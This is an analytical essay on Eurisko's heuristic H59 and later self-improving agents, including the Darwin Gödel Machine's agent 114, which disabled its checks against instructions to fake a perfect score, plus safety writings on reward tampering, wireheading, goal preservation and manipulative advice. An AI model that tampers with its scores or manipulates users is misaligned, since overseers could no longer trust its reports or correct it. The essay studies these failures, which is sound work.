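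Their program starts with one coding agent, which is a language model together with the code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its own performance, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The program is more likely to pick agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any agent in the archive.

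The agents can therefore change their tools, their instructions to the model and how they work through a task, but not the model, the archive or the method for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the selection method fixed to save computing time, and they suggest that later versions might let agents edit both.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Most of this improvement seems to be real. An agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, without any exposure to Polyglot during development. Tampering with one test would not produce a gain on another. The gain was smaller for an agent developed on Polyglot, which scored 24.5 percent on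 SWE-bench, up from 20.0.

Write access also seems to have contributed to the gains. In a comparison run, only the original agent made changes, never an improved version of it. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off.

### A false perfect score

Zhang and colleagues found a clear case of score tampering in a separate experiment. The model they used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote as if it had used a tool when it had not. In one example, it described six successful software tests without having run any. The researchers asked whether their program could fix this.

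They gave each agent three tasks. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding imaginary tool use. An agent that avoided it completely could earn up to one more point for using real tools every time it called the model. The score was the average over the tasks, so the maximum was 2.

The search ran for 150 rounds. Agent 96 scored 1.67 legitimately and partly solved the problem. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 without fixing the fault. Despite an instruction not to, it had altered something the checks depended on, so they could no longer detect the fault.

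Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents while they modified themselves, having found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see it. They give no rate for either condition and describe only this one case in detail, so the size of the effect is unknown. There may have been other cases in the 150 rounds, so the rate of gaming could be higher than 1 in 150.

Hiding the checks failed here because the program could still reach the evidence the evaluator used, even though it could not reach the evaluator itself. Lenat's protected layer might have failed for the same reason.

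A false score also affects what a search does next, much as a high Worth led Eurisko to use H59 more. The program chose parents roughly in proportion to their scores. If the choice had been strictly proportional and the two agents had the same number of offspring, agent 114 would have become a parent 20 percent more often than agent 96. Any offspring could inherit the altered code and the false score.

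As further precautions, the researchers ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes and kept a full record of each agent's ancestry. They reported no harmful or malicious behaviour. They suggest that future work explore a part of the system that agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. Lenat's protected layer was an early version of part of this idea.

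### Wider write access

Other recent programs let the model change more. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which alters its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds and revises its tools while repairing software. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) singles out Gödel Agent and a later system, Hyperagents, because they can also edit the procedure by which they make changes. Eurisko could also edit that procedure but never did so successfully, whereas these newer systems improved their performance in several fields.

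A program can edit its procedure for making changes without being able to edit its score, if an outside test still decides which versions survive. But the more of itself a program can edit, the more places where a change could affect the evidence that reaches that test.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also in the survey, scores an agent partly by how productive its whole line of descendants is. This guards against favoring an agent that does well once but has unproductive descendants. It would offer less protection against a false score that descendants inherit, since the whole line would then look successful.

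### What training on human text changes

The comparison with Eurisko is weakest on where the changes come from. Eurisko made generic edits to its rules and relied on selection to keep the useful ones. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model reads a log, describes an improvement in words and writes working code for it.

The model learned to do this from a vast amount of human writing, which presumably included programs that pass their tests by taking shortcuts and discussions of people who cheat on measurements. It may also have included the story of H59. A model could therefore produce a known trick on its first attempt, before any selection had taken place. Agent 114 is consistent with this, because it was only two modifications away from the starting agent. But the search made many attempts, and one of them could have disabled the checks by accident. The published change to agent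 114's code could be either a deliberate evasion or a careless reorganization.

Unlike H59, Agent 114 also broke an explicit instruction. Eurisko could not have understood a request in English to leave the list of discoverers alone. A language model can usually follow such a request, and its training may both discourage cheating and supply examples of it. The experiment used only one model, so it cannot show which influence is stronger.

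Finally, selection in Eurisko acted on the rules, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine it acts only on the code around a model that never changes. Any tendency the model has to take shortcuts was there before the first round and remains in every agent, including those that got their scores without shortcuts.

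## How have AI safety writers read Eurisko?

Eric Drexler discussed Eurisko in *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book on nanotechnology, long before AI safety was a field. The fifth chapter, on machines that aid invention, presents Eurisko mainly as an encouraging example. Drexler treated the wargame victories as the work of a team and repeated Lenat's estimate that the program deserved about 40 percent of the credit, a detail that several later writers left out.

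Drexler also told the story of H59, the rule that took credit for other rules' results. Since Eurisko's heuristics varied and competed, he thought parasites would naturally appear among them. He wrote that H59 reached the highest possible rating, where Lenat reported 999 out of 1000, but otherwise he kept close to Lenat's account. The story did not alarm him. He described Lenat as strengthening the program's defences against parasites, much like an immune system, and in that chapter he worried instead that automated design would speed up a race between rival powers.

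### Omohundro and counterfeit success

The same rule had a more ominous role in the work of Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even AI systems with harmless goals would develop harmful tendencies unless their designers took care to prevent it. He used H59 when he came to how such systems measure their own success. A short talk he gave that year, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), does not mention Eurisko but lays out the reasoning with a chess-playing robot:

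1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. It does not matter what the goal is or how somebody built the system.
2. One possible action is to change its own software. A faster algorithm helps the system from then on, but a change that altered its goal would do lasting damage by its present standards. The system therefore has reason to study itself closely and make its goal explicit first.
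3. It will express the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. Otherwise it may waste its resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in a circle and never end up better off.
4. It will protect this function from change. An agent that loves books has no reason to become one that burns them. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions, such as a system that deters attackers by adopting a taste for revenge.
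5. The system also has to measure its success. The robot has a register in its memory that counts the games it has won. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, a sub-program can simply increase the number without playing. If its goal is to win games, a false count is worthless to it.
6. A system with the second kind of goal will therefore protect its measuring system from corruption as well.

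H59 fits the fifth step well. Omohundro described a rule that searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. In Lenat's account, H59 used the same trick, but on conjectures rather than rules.

Eurisko doesn't support the sixth step, because it did nothing to defend its records. It was Lenat who noticed the problem and put some code out of the rules' reach. Omohundro could fairly reply that his prediction covers only powerful systems that can foresee the effects of their changes, but then the first four steps have to support the prediction without evidence from Eurisko.

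He was also sceptical of barriers like Lenat's. He expected that a powerful system trying to improve itself without access to its own code would find a workaround, perhaps by building a second program to do the forbidden work. Eurisko's rules could not plan such a workaround; at most, a mutation might have found a gap in the barrier by chance.

### Yudkowsky and the chain reaction

Later in 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, asked why Eurisko's self-improvement had petered out. In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky (2008) thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, but it "did not go foom". "Foom" is his word for a sudden, runaway gain in ability.

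He was thinking of a nuclear chain reaction. Each fission in a reactor releases neutrons that can cause more fissions, and k is the average number of further fissions that each one causes. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. For self-improvement, k is the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

Yudkowsky's example was an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into faster code. Suppose it makes itself 20 percent faster, which lets it find 20 percent more speedups in the same time. The second pass brings the total gain to 24 percent and the third to 24.8 percent. The compiler's speed, relative to the original, approaches a limit:

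1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k) = 1.25, for k = 0.2

He argued that Eurisko had the same problem, even though it could modify the rules that modified other rules. He considered it more recursive than humans or natural selection in that respect. But its changes, he said, were either blind or produced by simple procedures, and too few led to further improvements. It lacked what he called "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most bad options.

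His facts are mostly right, and he mentioned that Lenat helped to prune the heuristics, but he called the winner of an American tournament the "world champion". More importantly, he made Eurisko's loop sound more complete than it was. Eurisko's changes to its own control code always caused bugs, and Lenat himself rescued the project by splitting the heuristics' code among small slots.

Yudkowsky did not try to measure k, but Lenat's figures for mathematics allow a rough estimate. Eurisko started with 50 heuristics and found 11 valuable new ones in about 500 hours, or 0.22 per original heuristic. If k is 0.22, the total levels off at about 64. But unlike a neutron, which is gone once it has caused a fission, a heuristic remains and can produce more. If each heuristic, old or new, kept yielding 0.22 new ones every 500 hours, there would be about 365 after ten such periods. One run is not enough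 to determine which would have happened. That depends on whether heuristics become less productive as the program moves into new areas, as Lenat believed AM's had.

The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in a long debate about the speed of AI progress, preferred Lenat's own explanation. Lenat thought that AI researchers overrated the design of their programs, and that a clever design could achieve only so much before somebody had to give it more knowledge. On this view, Eurisko needed knowledge more than insight. Lenat had gone on to build Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts, which Yudkowsky had called a waste of Lenat's life. A comment under the post, almost certainly Hanson's, objected that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's theory without explaining what was wrong with it. Hanson also found the theory plausible in *I Heart Cyc*, which he wrote as part of the debate.

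Yudkowsky replied with a list of his earlier essays. Another commenter summarized their argument that nobody can build an AI by entering separate facts, because it needs something that generates them. Language models have since supported part of each position. They needed an enormous amount of content, as Hanson would have expected, but nobody typed it in as separate facts. Hanson also seems to have been wrong to expect programs that could use Cyc well before programs that could use ordinary human writing.

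One commenter drew a much broader lesson, arguing that all insights eventually run out, as Eurisko's heuristics did, so applying rules to rules cannot produce endless gains. A single program from the early 1980s is weak evidence for such a general claim.

### The dispute over building another

In 2008 Yudkowsky took some comfort from Eurisko's history. He wrote that destroying the world evidently took more than Eurisko, "as Lenat's experimental test informed us". But in 2009 he objected when someone proposed repeating the experiment.

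*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, proposed that volunteers write an open version of Eurisko that anyone could test. The post called it laughable that nobody had reproduced a supposed breakthrough in nearly thirty years. It suggested that Eurisko might have been another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language.

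Yudkowsky wrote that he was glad the source code was unpublished and that rebuilding the program would not help humanity. He argued that Friendly AI, his term for AI that is reliably good for people, would need an exact theory of its own intelligence so that it could modify itself precisely, whereas Eurisko's method was to throw together whatever worked. He wrote that following this method far enough would lead to "shattered planets", but that Eurisko itself was not far enough along.

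His other reason was that he did not know the range of possible self-modifying programs well, so he saw a noticeable chance of disaster in anything even slightly more advanced than what people had already tried. This is compatible with his remark of the previous year, since Lenat's run tested only Lenat's program. But the same argument would count against many ordinary improvements in software, and one commenter said that computing in general was a first step on the same path.

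Many participants found such caution excessive. One said they had spent half an hour with Lenat's papers without learning even what the main loop looked like, so there was no danger of anyone rebuilding Eurisko by accident. Another cited a well-regarded 2005 paper in which a learning program controlled a monkey in a simulated five-by-five playroom, and doubted that such a program would escape and take over the world. A third replied that ape and human brains are very similar, yet humans have had a very different effect on the world, so a small technical step might have large results.

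Writers also disagreed about secrecy. One critic argued that secrecy would help a reckless developer get ahead of mainstream researchers, who ought to be at least as well informed. Others thought researchers would learn something from a rebuilt Eurisko, just as early aircraft builders had made machines fly before there was a full theory of flight. Those who favored caution doubted that knowledge of ad hoc programs would help anyone build a safe one.

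A commenter called asciilifeform was surprised that Yudkowsky believed in Eurisko's achievements at all, when nobody except Lenat had seen the code. The commenter suspected that Eurisko was a "mechanical Turk", a reference to the chess-playing automaton with a man hidden inside. The recovery of a working program in 2023 rules out the strongest version of that suspicion, but doesn't settle how much Lenat contributed. The commenter also said that destruction by an AI would be a more honourable end than slow decline, but that preference has no bearing on whether Eurisko was dangerous.

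The most persistent opponent, rwallace, thought the caution was itself dangerous. He argued that humanity could not survive forever on one planet and needed software that could handle great complexity to get beyond it. He imagined a young researcher who would have learned something crucial by rebuilding Eurisko, but was frightened by the warnings and went to work for a video game company instead.

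A critic broke this argument into six claims and put a probability on each:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Progress depends on breakthroughs in managing complexity | 0.5 |
| Strong self-improvement is impossible | 0.9 |
| Human-level AI is neither near nor dangerous | 0.9 |
| The person put off would have been crucial | 0.1 |
| Worries about safety would put that person off | 0.01 |
| The time left for scientific progress is short | 0.05 |

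The product is about 1 in 50,000, almost entirely because the last three numbers are so small. But these numbers were guesses, and if each of the last three were ten times higher, the product would be about 1 in 50. Deciding whether to rebuild Eurisko would also require estimating the chance that the new program would do serious harm.

rwallace was on firmer ground when he denied that Eurisko had improved itself in any important way. He considered its changes to itself trivial, and thought its real success was in the wargame, a formal puzzle whose rules Lenat had programmed in. He called that machine learning, not self-improvement. A critic replied that Eurisko had applied its lessons again after the organizers changed the rules. rwallace answered that much the same strategy had won both times, which is doubtful, because the second fleet was nearly the opposite of the first. What carried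 over was the "nearly extreme" heuristic. Still, that heuristic made Eurisko better at designing fleets. It did not obviously make the program better at inventing heuristics, and Yudkowsky's chain reaction requires improvement of that kind.

Another participant argued that if Lenat could see when Eurisko was malfunctioning and repair it, a later program could do the same for its successor. rwallace objected that this led to a regress, because a new version's most important ability is producing the next version, so a full test would have to include building that one and the one after it. The proposed answer was to test the successor on other hard problems whose solutions the older version could check. This would catch many faults, but probably not one like Eurisko's exchange of EQUAL for EQ, whose errors could stay hidden for a long time.

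### Yampolskiy and Bostrom

In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveyed score tampering, which he called wireheading. The term comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward centres of their own brains and neglected food, water and sleep. Yampolskiy considered examples in machines very rare, and the two he gave both came from Eurisko.

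One was H59, described in Omohundro's words. The other was Lenat's recollection that he came in some mornings to find Eurisko had stopped working overnight. It had changed its standards so that making no errors counted for as much as making discoveries, and it could then do perfectly well by doing nothing. Under the terms used here, this is also score tampering, but where H59 falsified a record, Eurisko changed what its score rewarded and then met the new standard without falsifying anything.

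Yampolskiy credited this recollection to Lenat's 1983 paper. It seems instead to come from an essay Lenat wrote in the 1990s about HAL, the computer in the film *2001*. If so, Lenat was remembering events from well over a decade earlier, and the story is weaker evidence than the 1983 date suggests. In that recollection, he said only that it had happened "often", without giving a number.

Yampolskiy also wrote that Lenat solved his problems by separating the code for the reward function from the code that Eurisko could modify. This is more definite than Lenat's 1983 report, which mentioned only protecting a small amount of "meta-level" code. Yampolskiy thought such a barrier would probably work for programs less capable than people, but he expected it to fail with a superintelligent program, which might break the barrier, get someone else to break it, or pressure its designers.

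Omohundro and Yampolskiy both use H59 in their arguments but reach different conclusions. Omohundro expected advanced systems to protect their measures of success, provided their goals were about the world rather than the value in a register. Yampolskiy concluded that the problem remained unsolved, although many people believed such systems would choose not to tamper with those measures. Eurisko's case doesn't show who was right, because no part of the program could compare a real success with a fake one and choose between them.

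Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, from the same year, makes more modest use of the tournament. Bostrom, a philosopher, included the wargame in a table of games that computers had mastered, and classed the performance as superhuman in collaboration with a human. That qualification fits Lenat's 60/40 split, but the comparison is only with the other entrants, and a six-round knockout could hold a few dozen people at most.

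### Krakovna's list

Many people now encounter Eurisko in a list of misbehaving AI systems that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began to compile in 2018. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she limited the list to examples that were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". She took many of them from earlier lists.

One copy of the list *Specification Gaming Examples* has two entries on Eurisko. The "authorship" entry describes a game-playing agent that earned points by falsely naming itself as the author of valuable items. The trick was actually done by H59, a single heuristic with no known connection to the game, and it gained Worth, not points. The entry cites Johnson's 1984 article, but Johnson kept the stories of H59 and the game apart, so the mistake must have arisen later. Another version of the list drops the game and correctly gives the intended goal as the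 discovery of valuable heuristics, but it still attributes the trick to Eurisko as a whole.

The "fleet" entry is right that Eurisko won twice by exploiting loopholes, but its example of a very large number of stationary, defenceless ships matches neither the armoured fleet of 1981 nor the fast one of 1982. The entry also lists Lenat as the author but Johnson's article as the source.

The rules plainly allowed buying many small ships, so this was not a loophole. The crew of 101 or the lifeboat would have been a better example of one.

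It is also unclear whether Eurisko's fleets were an example of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective "without achieving the intended outcome". Lenat gave Eurisko its objective and wanted to win, so the fleets achieved the outcome he intended. They disappointed the tournament's organizers, who had written rules for a contest between plausible warships. The case therefore fits the definition if the specification is the rulebook, but not if it is the task Lenat set his program.

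The list puts rule exploitation and score tampering under one heading, for Eurisko and for other programs. GenProg, which repairs software by simulated evolution, has an entry of each kind. In one, it had to produce sorted output and produced an empty list, which counts as sorted. In the other, it interfered with stored answers, and this gave every program a perfect score. A more precise test might have prevented the first but not the second.

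### After the code turned up

The recovery of Eurisko's code in 2023 made some of these claims easier to check, but not every retelling has become more careful. A LessWrong encyclopedia article, revised after Lenat's death that year, calls Eurisko one of the first recursively self-improving systems and says that neither code nor technical specifications were released while Lenat lived. That is true of the code, but Lenat published a long description of the program in 1983.

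The article compares some of Eurisko's rules, including H59, to viruses. The comparison goes too far, because viruses get their hosts to copy them, and Lenat did not report that H59 copied itself. Drexler and Omohundro's term, "parasite", is more accurate. The article also places H59 in its account of the wargame, as Krakovna's list had done.

In a 2024 forum discussion that wodow started, a user called thom recalled that people on the early mailing lists about superhuman AI spoke of Eurisko with reverence. He was sure he remembered a much younger Yudkowsky warning that Lenat should have seen some chance of a runaway when he first started the program. This is one person's memory, though it fits what Yudkowsky wrote in 2009. thom suspected that Eurisko's achievements were slightly exaggerated and owed a good deal to human help.

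### Three readings

AI safety writers have read Eurisko as a warning about self-improvement, an example of rule exploitation, or an example of score tampering. The evidence is better for some of these readings than for others.

| Reading | Who gives it | Episode | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about self-improvement | Yudkowsky; disputed by rwallace and others | heuristics that changed heuristics | Lenat reported some useful new heuristics, but no growing series of improvements |
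| Rule exploitation | Krakovna | the tournament fleets | a printed fleet list and independent complaints about the rules, but only Lenat's word for how the program found the designs |
| Score tampering | Drexler, Omohundro, Yampolskiy, Krakovna | H59 | Lenat's word alone, though rules did have access to the records |

Score tampering also makes the warning about self-improvement harder to assess. Comparing the Worth of new and old heuristics, the natural test of whether Eurisko was getting better at improving itself, is unreliable because a rule could score highly without discovering anything, as H59 did when it reached 999. The average could rise because the program was finding better rules, or because more of its rules were adding their names to other rules' discoveries. Distinguishing the two would require a measure that the rules could not alter, such as how many battles their fleets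 won in the simulator.

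## Do these episodes count against the view that search is safe?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for something like benign search in a May 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organization. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a forum post, reprints the part about using AI as a tool. His example is Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores them on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that such a program has no reason to trick anyone, and that it is a category error to describe it as wanting something.

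Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as differing only in their second instruction. Both first calculate which action would score best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains the result to the user, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this separation and, less confidently, that intelligence in general would too. A tool could still misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

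Drexler, who had written about H59 in 1986, later argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI could consist of many specialized services instead of one general agent. One of his examples, a service for engineering design, closely resembles Eurisko's fleet search. The user explains what they want, one component turns this into a technical specification, and the core of the system repeatedly proposes, simulates and scores designs. No component has the task of improving its own structure or bringing about a preferred state of the world.

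Neither writer claims that search cannot go wrong. But the simple view, that a program does no harm by searching, depends on three claims:

1. A high-scoring answer is one that people want.
2. A search changes its candidates but never its evaluator.
3. A search does no harm if people inspect its output.

Eurisko was only partly a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Its fleet designs were lists of ships, and Lenat decided whether to enter them. But Eurisko also wrote heuristics and ran them, usually overnight, before anyone had approved them.

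### Is a high-scoring answer one that people want?

The fleets gave Lenat what he wanted but not what the game's designers wanted, so whether search was safe here depends on whose wishes count. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on the same debate, notes that people can misuse even a safe tool. The tournament was a very mild case of search helping its user while disadvantaging others.

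The answer also depends on what the score stands for. Lenat observed that a discovery program cannot get beyond the knowledge in its simulator. Given a simulator built on Newton's physics, it may rediscover Newton's laws but not Einstein's. Likewise, a program that learns from a simulator with loopholes will learn the loopholes. This did Lenat no harm, because the printed rules decided who won the tournament. But a navy that used the same simulator to plan real warships might have put 101 people on a ship that needed 99, to take advantage of a rounding rule that doesn't apply to real explosions.

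Eurisko's work on three-dimensional microchips is a more favourable case. The program proposed devices, worked out how they would behave, and judged them by qualities such as size, speed and power consumption. James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer, advised on the project and was to find ways to build any interesting designs. One small device computed two logical functions, NAND and OR, at once and became the basic building block of the team's chip designs. Lenat mentioned no loopholes in this work, but he also did not report testing a manufactured device, so these designs had done well only by the program's model of a chip.

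A score is safer to rely on the more closely it matches what people care about. *Tools versus agents*, a forum post, gives an extreme example of a poor match. A program asked to prevent human suffering might list two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. If the program is a tool, nothing happens until somebody chooses a plan, and anybody would reject the first. Karnofsky can therefore accept that terrible answers sometimes score highly, as long as people can recognize them.

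### Can a search change its evaluator?

H59 shows that symbolic search can be unsafe, but it does not refute Karnofsky's definition of a tool. That definition assumes that the measure and the data are fixed, whereas Eurisko's rules could change both.

The case is harder to reconcile with Drexler's argument about efficiency. He expected strong selection to remove activity that does not contribute to a component's task, because such activity wastes resources. H59 contributed nothing, yet selection kept it. Selection removes useless activity only if that activity does not also raise the score. Drexler's separate, stable components should make this kind of tampering harder, but that protection comes from the separation rather than from efficiency.

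Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more exact way to distinguish H59 from the fleets. They study programs that choose actions to earn as much as possible of a number called the reward, and they separate the reward a program receives from the reward its designers intended. In simplified notation:

```
O  = L(S)     the record of the situation
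r  = F(O)     the reward the program receives
r* = F*(S)    the reward the designers intended
```

S is the actual situation, and L is the link that turns it into a record, such as a camera or a list of discoverers. F is the scoring rule in force, and F* is the one the designers had in mind. A program can receive more than it should, with r higher than r*, in three ways. It can change F, which Everitt and colleagues call reward function tampering. It can change L beyond what the designers allowed for, which they call input tampering. Or it can leave both alone and find a situation that F overrates, which they call gaming and do not count as tampering.

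Their running example is a grid in which a program should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the scoring rule starts out reversed, giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The program can visit a user to have the rule corrected, but it can also flip either number itself by stepping on a certain square. It gets the most reward by setting both numbers to +1 and collecting both rocks and diamonds. In another version, the program can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with them and then going to the goal area. If the scoring rule counted glass as diamond, a program that collected glass would be gaming the rule, because it would have changed neither F nor L.

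Several episodes from earlier sections fit this scheme.

| Episode | What changed | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Fleets with spare crew, lifeboats and so on | the ships; the game's rules and the battle records stayed as they were | gaming |
| H59 | the list of discoverers that Eurisko used to assign credit | input tampering |
| Lenat's recollection that Eurisko came to value avoiding errors as much as making discoveries | the scoring rule | reward function tampering |
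| Agent 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine | something that the checks relied on | input tampering |

Applying this to Eurisko is an analogy, because Everitt and colleagues ask when a program that maximizes reward would have reason to tamper, and H59 did not weigh reasons. But the classification depends only on what changed, and they accept that tampering may not always need advanced reasoning.

It also depends on what people took for granted. The squares that flip the scoring rule are ordinary floor unless somebody has decided they represent the rule. In Eurisko, Lenat assumed that a rule's name would appear on a conjecture only if the rule had helped produce it. Worth meant something only if this was true, but at first nothing in the program enforced it.

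### Does inspection make a search safe?

Lenat could not explain H59's score from his daily reviews and had to watch the rule run. Yet Eurisko was unusually easy for him to inspect. He had built the program, its pieces of code were short, and he could ask it what a function was for, how long the function usually took and why the program had called it.

He could also have checked everything in some fields. In mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours, or about 24 in a 12-hour night, which one person could read in a morning. In chip design, only about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. Anyone who looks only at the best-scoring candidates in such a search relies on the evaluator to pick the right ones. They will never see a good design that received a low score, though they may notice a bad one that received a high score.

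People who inspect a program's answers can also reject good ones. Experienced players jeered at both of Lenat's fleets. If he had let them veto designs that looked wrong, he would probably have entered much more conventional fleets and lost.

Eurisko harmed the system it was running on when it overwrote information that Lisp keeps about atoms. The damage stayed inside Lenat's computers, but checking the results the next morning would not have prevented it, because it happened before there was any output to inspect.

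People also need to be able to interrupt a program, and Eurisko's design made surprisingly little provision for this. The program responded quickly when a user interrupted, but Lenat wrote that it did so only out of courtesy, as defined by its rules, and that this behavior was not built into the system. Eurisko was also supposed to adapt its manner to its users. Some groups, such as AI researchers, enjoyed watching a program keep full control, while for mathematicians it would "simulate being a quite subservient program". Lenat wanted to make a good first impression on outside experts, and the user models were still very simple. Still, how obedient the program appeared was a poor guide to how much control the user had. There is no sign that Eurisko misled anyone this way, and an operator could always stop the machine, as one did in March 1981.

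### What a suggestion conceals

Yudkowsky's answer to Karnofsky was that showing people a plan is a more complicated act than it sounds. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, examined a short sketch of a program in which Karnofsky had tried to make the idea precise. The program goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, rates the outcomes by what the user wants, and reports the best action. Yudkowsky found four steps that the sketch did not explain:

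- working out what the user wants;
- predicting what each action would lead to;
- finding a good action without trying them all;
- explaining the result to the user.

He used Rubik's Cube to show why the search step matters. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but finding short solutions is hard. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and about 15 more to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. In a large search, the answer therefore depends on the search method as well as the measure used to score solutions. Eurisko's fleets, for example, might have had no lifeboat if one had not happened to survive a simulated battle.

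The explanation step matters most for inspection. A chess program's full reason for a move may be a tree of billions of positions. A program might propose a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, and nobody could tell by reading the sequence whether the protein would fold as predicted. Eurisko's fleets were much easier to check. After seeing the ships, some of its 1981 opponents needed only a few calculations to decide they would lose.

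Asking for answers that people can understand creates another difficulty, which Yudkowsky illustrated with a commenter's example. Someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that they will certainly die of it soon, and predicts that they will respond by ending their life. This would eliminate the disease at no cost, so the answer scores very well. A tool that scores its replies by their effect on the listener is choosing its words for their consequences.

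Drexler proposed a way to avoid this, partly in response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In Drexler's summary, Bostrom worried that a question-answering system might recruit people as its unwitting tools. Drexler accepted that a useful design system would need the abilities that make this possible, such as modelling the world, planning and conversing with people. His remedy was to change what the system optimizes. Let V be the value of a plan if the client follows it, and p the probability that they do. Suppose a plan nobody follows is worth nothing.

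| Plan | V | p | p × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, described plainly | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| B, described persuasively | 80 | 0.9 | 72 |

An adviser that optimizes for results maximizes p × V, so it recommends B and has reason to make B's description even more persuasive. An adviser that optimizes for results assuming the client follows the plan maximizes V alone, so it recommends A and gains nothing from persuasion. This assumption also resolves the disease example, because a false prediction of death is not a treatment and would score nothing as one.

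Eurisko did not separate a rule's usefulness from its appeal to Lenat. He rewarded heuristics that he "understood and liked", so both affected a rule's score. Of two equally useful rules, the one that looked more sensible would have tended to get the higher Worth. Nothing suggests that Eurisko produced rules in order to please him, but over many mornings his rewards would have favoured rules that pleased him. Drexler himself warned that competition for users can have the same effect on a larger scale, because the most popular advisers may be the most seductive ones.

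### Would isolating the evaluator be enough?

Someone who thinks search is safe can reply that the problem with H59 came from a fault in how Eurisko was built. Without write access to the records, the rule would only have wasted a little computing time. Lenat drew much the same conclusion when he moved some code to a protected layer.

Everitt and colleagues use diagrams in which arrows show what can influence what, and these make clear how much the reply achieves. In Eurisko, a rule could affect its Worth by two routes:

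```
rule → better conjectures  → Worth
rule → list of discoverers → Worth
```

Isolation removes the lower route. If it works, no rule can profit by signing a conjecture, however the search changes the rules.

The fleets used a different route, and there was only one:

```
ship design → simulated battle → score
```

A ship with a spare pair of crew members and a ship with well-chosen armour both gain their scores this way, so blocking this way of scoring to stop the loopholes would also stop the search from finding good ships. The only remedy is to improve the rules of the simulated battle, which is difficult. The tournament's organizers tried it in 1982. According to Lenat, their changes disabled most of the unusual features of his first fleet but opened up a different set of rule combinations to exploit.

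Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely even against tampering, since a sufficiently capable program may find a way around most defences. They prefer to remove the reason to tamper. One method is to have the program judge future outcomes by its present scoring rule, so that it gains nothing from a more generous rule later. In their grid world, the result depends on whether the program takes into account that a new rule would change its later behaviour. If it does, it protects its present rule, even though that rule is wrong, by avoiding the user, and it collects rocks. If it plans as though its rule will never change, it has no reason to avoid being corrected, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

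These methods suit programs that predict the results of their actions. H59 predicted nothing, so there was no plan for Lenat to redirect, and isolation was probably the best he could do. Everitt and colleagues note that even where the methods work, they leave open how to specify a good reward. A program with no reason to tamper could still design fleets like those of 1981.

### Which versions of the view survive?

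These episodes refute the unqualified view that a program can do no harm if it only searches. Eurisko corrupted its own scores and damaged its own software while searching. The harm was small, but the view rules out any harm.

These episodes don't contradict Karnofsky's narrower claim that a tool has no reason to deceive its user. H59's score misled Lenat, but nothing in his account suggests that the rule or the program was trying to mislead him. Still, a false score can lead to the same bad decision whether or not the error is deliberate.

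The episodes are also compatible with a conditional version of the view, that a search is reasonably safe if its candidates cannot reach the evaluator or anything else of value, and if nobody acts on an answer before checking it against what they want. BACON met these conditions, because a formula could not alter the data and a scientist could test it on new measurements. The fleet search came close to meeting them, but the search for heuristics did not, because Eurisko used its new rules before anyone had seen them.

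In practice, the hardest condition to keep is that people check before the program acts. Karnofsky suggested that a self-improving tool could stop after a set number of rounds and hand over a new tool. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software does not wait for approval. Computers reallocate memory without it, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Lenat had a similar reason to let Eurisko run unattended, because a machine that waited for him after every new heuristic would have sat idle for most of the night.

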